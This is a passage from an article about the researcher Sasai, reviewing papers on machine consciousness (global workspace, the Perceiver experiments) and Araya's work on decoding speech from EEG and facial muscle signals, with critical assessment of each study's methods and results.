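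Sasai and his colleagues argue that mental time travel needs all three mechanisms. The internal model generates the scene, the workspace selects and holds the relevant parts, and the attention schema keeps track of who is doing the imagining. Without the attention schema, an agent would manage a strong form of preplay but could not prepare well for future needs. Without the internal model, it would adapt quickly but would have to learn everything from real events.

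An agent that can practise in imagination needs less real experience to learn a skill, so it scores higher on Chollet's measure of intelligence. Part of this gain is lost because the agent must first learn its internal model, and that knowledge counts against it in the ratio. The model is worth learning if it serves many different tasks. Sasai and his co-authors called mental time travel in the real world "a kind of Turing Test" for access consciousness, since success would be strong evidence of it, though failure would not be evidence either way.

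### How far the argument goes

The paper contains no experiments, and its main finding, that all three theories connect consciousness to useful abilities, follows partly from choosing theories that explain what consciousness is for. One of the three was Kanai's own and only three years old, and the paper relies on it for the simulation that mental time travel requires. This reliance matters less because predictive processing, an older and better-known theory that also treats perception as the output of an internal model, could replace Kanai's.

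The paper sets IIT aside because it concerns phenomenal consciousness and applies to any system, regardless of its abilities. That is fair for a study of access consciousness, but IIT is still relevant to the question the films raise. Under IIT, machines that behave alike can differ in experience, as in the unfolding argument.

The difference between access and feeling is also why the paper doesn't conflict with Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras's *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022). They grant that a computer can arguably simulate access consciousness, but argue that phenomenal consciousness is independent of intelligence. People with severe disabilities, they argue, may be unable to solve problems that machines solve easily, yet are conscious, while programs that beat champions at Go are not. The first example is convincing, but the second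 assumes that the programs feel nothing, which is part of what they want to prove. Even together, the examples would not establish independence, just as height and weight are related even though some tall people weigh less than some short people. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras also measure intelligence by the share of computational problems a system can solve, so they count their Go program as highly intelligent, though it would score poorly on Chollet's measure.

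Others think a workspace might be enough for experience. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), VanRullen and Kanai had already discussed whether a network with a workspace might have phenomenal consciousness. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) uses workspace theory to argue that AI agents built on language models could be conscious. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the theory does not settle the question.

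The 2022 paper's description of AI as far from general intelligence is now out of date. Even the sceptical assessment of current language models in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) says that they pass versions of the Turing test. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, by a group that includes several researchers at Google DeepMind, presents a framework for assessing AI consciousness. It concludes, much like the 2022 paper, that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, but that the features many theories associate with consciousness would also make a system more generally capable. The group also sketches a design that combines an internal model, a workspace and an attention schema.

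But Chandaria and colleagues warn that the overlap may be an artefact. Researchers developed these theories mostly by studying humans, who are both conscious and intelligent, so the signs of consciousness they identified may actually be signs of intelligence. The same objection applies to the 2022 paper, which takes mental time travel as a sign of access consciousness because humans have it. An ability such as monitoring its own thinking can make a machine more intelligent without making it more likely to feel anything.

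In the group's model, the chance that current language models are capable of consciousness depends heavily on the choice of theory. On a generous reading of the evidence, it is 79 per cent if behaviour and computation matter most, and 10 per cent if a living body and its environment do. The group presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates.

### A workspace in a neural network

The other 2022 paper, *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace* (Juliani, Kanai and Sasai), did include experiments. It tested the Perceiver, a network that other researchers had designed for general machine learning without consciousness in mind. The Perceiver reads from a set of input modules into a small shared memory. A step called cross-attention determines how much to take from each module, according to its content. Self-attention then lets parts of the memory exchange information,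 and a second round of cross-attention passes the result to output modules.

Drawing on workspace theory, the team required the network to handle a changing set of modules, select among them, hold information over time and manipulate it. They compared the full network with three versions that lacked one or both kinds of attention. Each network received a series of small images divided into quadrants, with one module for each quadrant.

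In the simplest task, the network named the digit it was shown. In another, it named the digit shown two steps earlier. Each task had two harder variants. In one, the digit moved to a new quadrant after training, and in the other, a paler digit appeared elsewhere as a distraction. The last task, cue-recall, tested all four requirements. The network saw an instruction such as SUM, then marks in some of the quadrants, then four digits. If the instruction was SUM and the marked quadrants held 7 and 6, the right answer was 13.

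| Task (average accuracy, %) | Full Perceiver | No self-attention | No cross-attention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | 97 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Same, digit moved | 93 | 98 | 8 | 6 |
| Same, with distraction | 74 | 91 | 83 | 75 |
| Digit two steps back | 96 | 87 | 96 | 94 |
| Same, digit moved | 69 | 71 | 21 | 22 |
| Same, with distraction | 72 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| Cue-recall | 56 | 56 | 2 | 3 |

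The evidence for cross-attention is strong, since accuracy collapsed without it when the digit moved, because the network had become tuned to one position. Self-attention has weaker support. It seems to have helped with distractions in the two-steps-back task, but the full network had the lowest average of all when it only had to name the digit despite a distraction.

The paper reports inconsistent results for cue-recall. The text says that only the full network beat chance and concludes that both kinds of attention are necessary, but the results table gives the version without self-attention the same 56 per cent as the full network. If the table is right, self-attention made no difference in the task designed to test everything at once.

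*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors included Sasai, Kanai and Juliani, describes a more realistic test. A simulated agent searched scanned 3D rooms for the source of a sound, such as a dripping sink, that could stop before the agent got there. The agent with a workspace succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at most memory sizes. A standard agent did worse with a small memory but caught up when its memory was larger. In both agents, information about the target faded from memory soon after the sound stopped, although a workspace should sustain it. The team suggested that the task was too easy to show the benefits of a workspace, but also considered that the benefits might be trivial or that their list of workspace features lacked detail.

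Another problem is that a network can have a workspace without using it as the theory requires. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows that neither measuring accuracy nor removing parts, the two methods of the Perceiver study, can determine whether a network uses its workspace this way. In the paper's example, one module stores who is holding a football and another stores where everyone is. When the network gives the ball's location correctly, the first module may have sent the holder's name for the second to look up, as workspace theory requires, or it may have sent the location itself for the second to repeat.

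He and Wu tested whether a receiving module looks up the information in a message or only repeats it by substituting a message from a different scene. In one example, Jeff has the ball in one room and Bill is in the hospital in the original scene, while Bill has the ball in the kitchen in the other. If the module looks up the name from the new message in the original scene, it answers "hospital"; if it only repeats the message, it answers "kitchen". In their workspace-based language model, the answer matched the lookup 97 per cent of the time. But two other models that differed only in their training data gave opposite results, although neither their accuracy nor cutting the connection distinguished them. The Perceiver study therefore shows that the network can do some of what a workspace should do, but not that its modules use the shared information in the way the theory describes.

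### Sasai's own views

No interview or talk has turned up, in Japanese or English, in which Sasai says whether he thinks machines can be conscious, what moral status they might have or what risks AI poses. The positions in the two 2022 papers belong to all their authors. Juliani presented the longer one at an online seminar that November, according to World Wide's *Topic*, a seminar listing. Of the three papers, only the 2024 one lists each author's contributions, and it credits Sasai with supervision and reviewing and editing the text.

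## Araya: decoding speech from brain signals

Alongside the papers on machine consciousness, Sasai worked at Araya on recovering what a person is saying, or trying to say, from signals recorded by electrodes on the skin. He seems to have started as leader of a neurotechnology team, but researchmap gives only dates for his early posts. It lists three short posts between November 2020 and April 2022, and a current one that began that April. By 2023 he was Chief Research Officer.

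### The Internet of Brains

The speech work is part of Internet of Brains, a project that Kanai manages under Moonshot's first goal, a society free by 2050 from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time". The project develops brain–machine interfaces (BMIs), which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device. According to JST's *Development of IoB Interfaces* (2023), one group builds headphone-style EEG sensors, which people with cerebral palsy and others used to race avatars in the game *Fortnite*. Other groups work on electrodes that go inside the skull or into blood vessels.

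Sasai's group worked on "middleware", the software between the brain and the device. He also co-wrote a 2023 conference presentation with Misako Komatsu, whose group recorded brain signals from the surface of marmosets' brains and decoded from them what the animals were doing and which type of call they were making.

JST's *IoB Middleware* (2023) reports two demonstrations by Sasai's group. In the first, a user answered email in Gmail by saying colour words, which the system decoded from brain activity and used to operate the web page. ChatGPT drafted several replies based on the incoming message and earlier correspondence, and the user picked one. In the second, conducted with Arulkumaran's team, the system sent decoded words over the internet to an AI agent, which carried out the instruction with a remote robot arm.

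In the Gmail demonstration, the AI supplied most of the email's content. If there were four colours to choose from, each choice would carry only two bits of information, however long the resulting email. Relying on the AI in this way makes even a limited decoder useful, but the user can only choose from what the AI offers. JST gives no accuracy figures for either demonstration and describes trials with people who have speech or physical impairments as a future step.

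### Matching brain signals to speech

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) reports that surgically implanted electrodes can already decode attempted speech at conversational speed, with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. Scalp electrodes don't require surgery, but the skull and skin weaken the signal. Earlier EEG studies of speech had recorded each person for a few hours at most and used no more than 13 words. Sasai's group asked whether far more data would help.

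For *Scaling Law in Neural Data* (2024), Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues recorded one healthy man for 175 hours over 48 days. Sasai was the last and corresponding author. The man read aloud at his own pace from novels, text-based games and collections of sentences. He wore 128 electrodes over areas of the left hemisphere involved in language and speech movements.

The team cut the recordings into five-second segments, each with its EEG and the matching sound of the man's voice. They used an existing speech network, wav2vec 2.0, to turn each piece of sound into a set of numbers, or vector. They then trained a second network to produce a similar vector from the EEG alone. Training compared 512 segments at a time and minimized this quantity:

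L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(eᵢ · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eᵢ · aⱼ)]

Here eᵢ and aᵢ are the EEG and audio vectors for segment i, scaled to the same length, and N is 512. The product eᵢ · aⱼ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. L therefore falls as each EEG vector moves towards its own audio vector and away from the other 511. Nobody has to label the words, because the sound recording serves as the training target.

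The team tested the decoder on the final tenth of the recordings. It received the EEG from one segment and ranked 512 audio segments by how well they matched. It put the right one first 48.5 per cent of the time and in the top ten 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 and 2 per cent for guessing. When trained on only about ten hours of data, the decoder put the right segment first 2.5 per cent of the time.

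Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the test segments were not in the training data. However, 85 per cent of the distinct words in the test set also appeared in training.

The improvement seems to come from more data rather than a better network. With 2.9 hours of training data, the decoder ranked the right segment in its top ten out of 190 only 10.5 per cent of the time. A 2023 system by Défossez and colleagues reached 25.7 per cent with a similar amount of data, although for speech that people heard rather than spoke.

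*Development of EEG to Speech BCI Decoder* (Kanai, 2025) reports that top-1 accuracy reached 61.3 per cent in a later run, again among 512 phrases from one speaker. The summary gives 269 hours of data, but the main text describes training sets of up to 100 hours. The larger figure may be the total for the two EEG devices, which the team tested separately. Accuracy rose similarly with both devices.

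Marquardt and colleagues found the same kind of growth in a different task. One person silently read Sherlock Holmes stories, one word at a time, for about 49 hours. Decoding improved in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data and had not levelled off.

The decoder achieved 48 per cent accuracy when choosing among 512 recordings, one of which was always correct, so the figure does not mean that it could decode half of what the man said. A patient's device would have no recording of the sentence the patient was about to say. When Sato and colleagues generated speech directly from the EEG, the result resembled the man's voice, but the words were hard to make out. The decoder may also have used rhythm to identify segments. Its EEG vectors distinguished his speech from silence with 89 per cent accuracy, and the pattern of pauses can help tell one five-second segment from another.

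### Brain or muscle?

A more basic doubt is whether the decoder uses brain signals at all. When people speak, electrical activity from the muscles of the lips, jaw and tongue spreads to the scalp, where it can mask signals from the brain. A decoder that relied on this muscle activity could work well for healthy speakers but fail for someone who is paralysed.

To address this, the 2024 study recorded muscle activity, a technique called electromyography (EMG), using extra electrodes on the lips and around the left eye. The team used a filter that estimated how much of each EEG signal could be predicted from these electrodes and subtracted that part. They also gave the trained decoder the signals from the face instead of EEG. It still put the right segment in the top ten 14 to 29 per cent of the time, well above the 2 per cent expected by chance.

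Third, they trained new versions of the decoder on a mixture:

input = (1 − α) × EEG + α × EMG

The EMG came from a different segment, and α varied at random between 0 and 0.95. Because the added muscle signal belonged to the wrong sentence, a decoder that relied on it would make mistakes in training and learn to ignore it.

| Signal mixed into training | Eye only | Upper lip only | Lower lip only | EEG |
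|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 76.0 |
| Eye | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 72.3 |
| Upper lip | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 70.1 |
| Lower lip | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 69.0 |
| Average of the three | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 70.9 |

The columns show top-ten accuracy, in per cent, for each signal given to the decoder in the test. Mixing nearly eliminated the decoder's ability to decode from the face electrodes but lowered its accuracy with EEG by only four to seven points. The decoder therefore does not need the lip and eye signals in the form the face electrodes recorded. But the team did not record the tongue, jaw, temple or neck muscles. Muscle activity also reaches the 128 scalp electrodes in a spatial pattern that a decoder could learn to use, and a signal from the lips alone would not reproduce that pattern.

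In *Delineating neural contributions to electroencephalogram-based speech decoding* (2026), Sato and colleagues examined which electrodes and moments a decoder relied on when it identified spoken words. The amount of information an electrode shared with the EMG did not explain its importance. The decoder also relied on different moments from a decoder given only EMG.

The study included covert speech, which a person only imagines, so the speech muscles should be still. According to an abstract of the study, the important moments for overt (spoken) and covert speech overlapped significantly. The group's 2026 dataset paper instead describes the published study as finding that similar electrodes mattered, but at different times. If that is right, the similarity in electrodes still suggests that the signals come from the brain, but the timing does not support this.

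The dataset paper, *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026), also has the most direct measurements of the problem. It describes 1,020 hours of recordings, up from the original 175. The researchers compared speech with the pauses between utterances in the same recordings, so the day and electrode fit were identical. They looked at frequencies from 60 to 118 Hz, where muscles are still active but EEG power normally falls as frequency increases.

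In the raw recordings from all three speakers, power in this range typically rose with frequency during speech and fell during pauses. The slope was higher during speech in 841 of 853 recordings. Coherence between the EEG and the facial EMG was between 0.28 and 0.62.

The rise in power with frequency appeared in every channel, which suggested that it came from the reference electrode. EEG measures the voltage between each electrode and a reference point, which was usually on the bone behind the left ear, so muscle activity picked up there enters every channel. Subtracting the average of all the working channels cancels whatever they share. After this step, power no longer rose with frequency, and coherence fell to between 0.005 and 0.016, close to the chance level of 0.002 to 0.012.

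This is good evidence that ordinary processing can remove much of the contamination. However, the coherence test covers only the muscles near the lips and eye, and only frequencies above 60 Hz. In 2007, Whitham and colleagues used recordings made during paralysis to show that muscles contaminate EEG from about 20 Hz upwards. Sato and colleagues warn against treating high-frequency activity in the dataset as a brain signal without further checks, especially during speech, and add that signals from muscles, eyes and movement may remain after processing.

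The silent reading study offers some independent support for EEG decoding, since the reader did not speak. The EEG contained information about individual words, but about a third of this was lost without the electrodes at the back and lower sides of the head, so some of it probably reflected how the words looked. Inner speech is much harder to decode. Marquardt and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Csaky and colleagues tried to tell five imagined words apart and did little better than chance. The new dataset contains 28.5 hours of covert speech, but the paper does not report an attempt to decode it.

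### Silent speech

Many people who lose their speech can still move some facial muscles, so their muscle activity is useful information. *A Silent Speech Decoding System from EEG and EMG* (Inoue, Sato and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses both brain and muscle signals to decode silent speech, in which a person mouths words without making a sound. Sasai was again the last author of the paper, which appeared at the speech conference Interspeech.

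The participants were eight healthy people and one patient with a progressive neuromuscular disease who depended on a ventilator and could not make vocal sounds. The patient chose the 64 test words to cover daily needs. The most accurate version of the network had a separate first layer for each person, so that it could learn from recordings made with different equipment. This layer converted signals from any arrangement of electrodes into a common format that the rest of the network could process the same way for everyone.

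When the team trained a separate network on each person's own data, average accuracy was 70.1 per cent for the healthy speakers and 13.2 per cent for the patient, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance. Training on 220 hours of data from many people, including recordings of ordinary speech, raised accuracy to 95.3 per cent for the healthy speakers and 54.5 per cent for the patient. The patient, who had contributed only an hour of data, gained the most. The larger training set also helped in another language. After further training on an English speaker's facial EMG, the best version got 49.5 per cent of speech sounds wrong, compared with 61.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch.

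Inoue and colleagues did not report accuracy for EEG or EMG alone, so the results do not show how much the brain signals contributed. They suggest that accuracy was lower for the patient because his mouth movements differed from those of healthy speakers and because some words may look the same in EMG. Both explanations concern muscles, which suggests that muscles provided much of the useful signal.

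A full cap and electrodes on the face are impractical for everyday use, so Araya next tried electrodes around the ears. Inoue, Hatakeyama and Kita report 72 hours of such recordings from 24 healthy people and one person with incomplete locked-in syndrome (near-total paralysis with some remaining movement). Earlier recordings brought the training data to 282 hours. On the same 64-word task, accuracy was 56.6 per cent for healthy users and 47.3 per cent for the patient. In live use it fell to 47.2 and 26.5 per cent respectively, though the right word was among the top five guesses 76 and 49.1 per cent of the time.

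Kanai reports in *Development of Brain Computer Interface from EEG* that the patient repeated the full word list 136 times over 13 days. Adding recordings from other devices and speaking tasks to the around-ear recordings significantly improved the patient's results. But Inoue and colleagues estimate that the patient's own data counted for about four times as much as data from healthy speakers, so other people's recordings can only partly replace the patient's own.

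Users also had to recalibrate the device on the day of each live test. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AESSI* that healthy users first went through 640 words, and the patient went through the list 10 to 14 times. Their around-ear system needed no new calibration after at least three weeks, and five people used it live with 98 per cent accuracy. The two systems are not directly comparable, because theirs chose among 25 Mandarin sentences and all its users were healthy. Xu and colleagues also note that around-ear electrodes pick up activity from nearby temple, jaw and facial muscles. Araya's device may therefore rely on muscle activity too, even though the company calls its recordings EEG.

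### Few speakers, many hours

Araya has collected a great deal of data from very few people. The three speakers in the 2026 dataset are healthy men aged 22 to 44, and one of them provided about 814 of the 1,020 hours, including all the covert speech. Each of the patient studies had only one patient, probably the same person. Some evidence suggests that the decoder can be adapted to new conditions. In a study that Sato and colleagues cite, their group adapted it to a session seven months later with 30 minutes of new data, and also to a second speaker.

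Kanai hopes that large datasets will eventually make simple wearable devices more useful. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (Kanai, 2026) cites the speech results as part of the motivation for a decoder that uses only two scalp electrodes. The decoder tries to identify which of ten mental tasks a person is doing, and was correct about 30 per cent of the time without calibration.

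Sasai remains Araya's Chief Research Officer. He is the corresponding author on the 2026 dataset paper, where his listed contributions include helping to conceive the project, obtaining funding and supervising the work. The paper lists him at both Araya and Mesotron, Inc., in Tsukuba.
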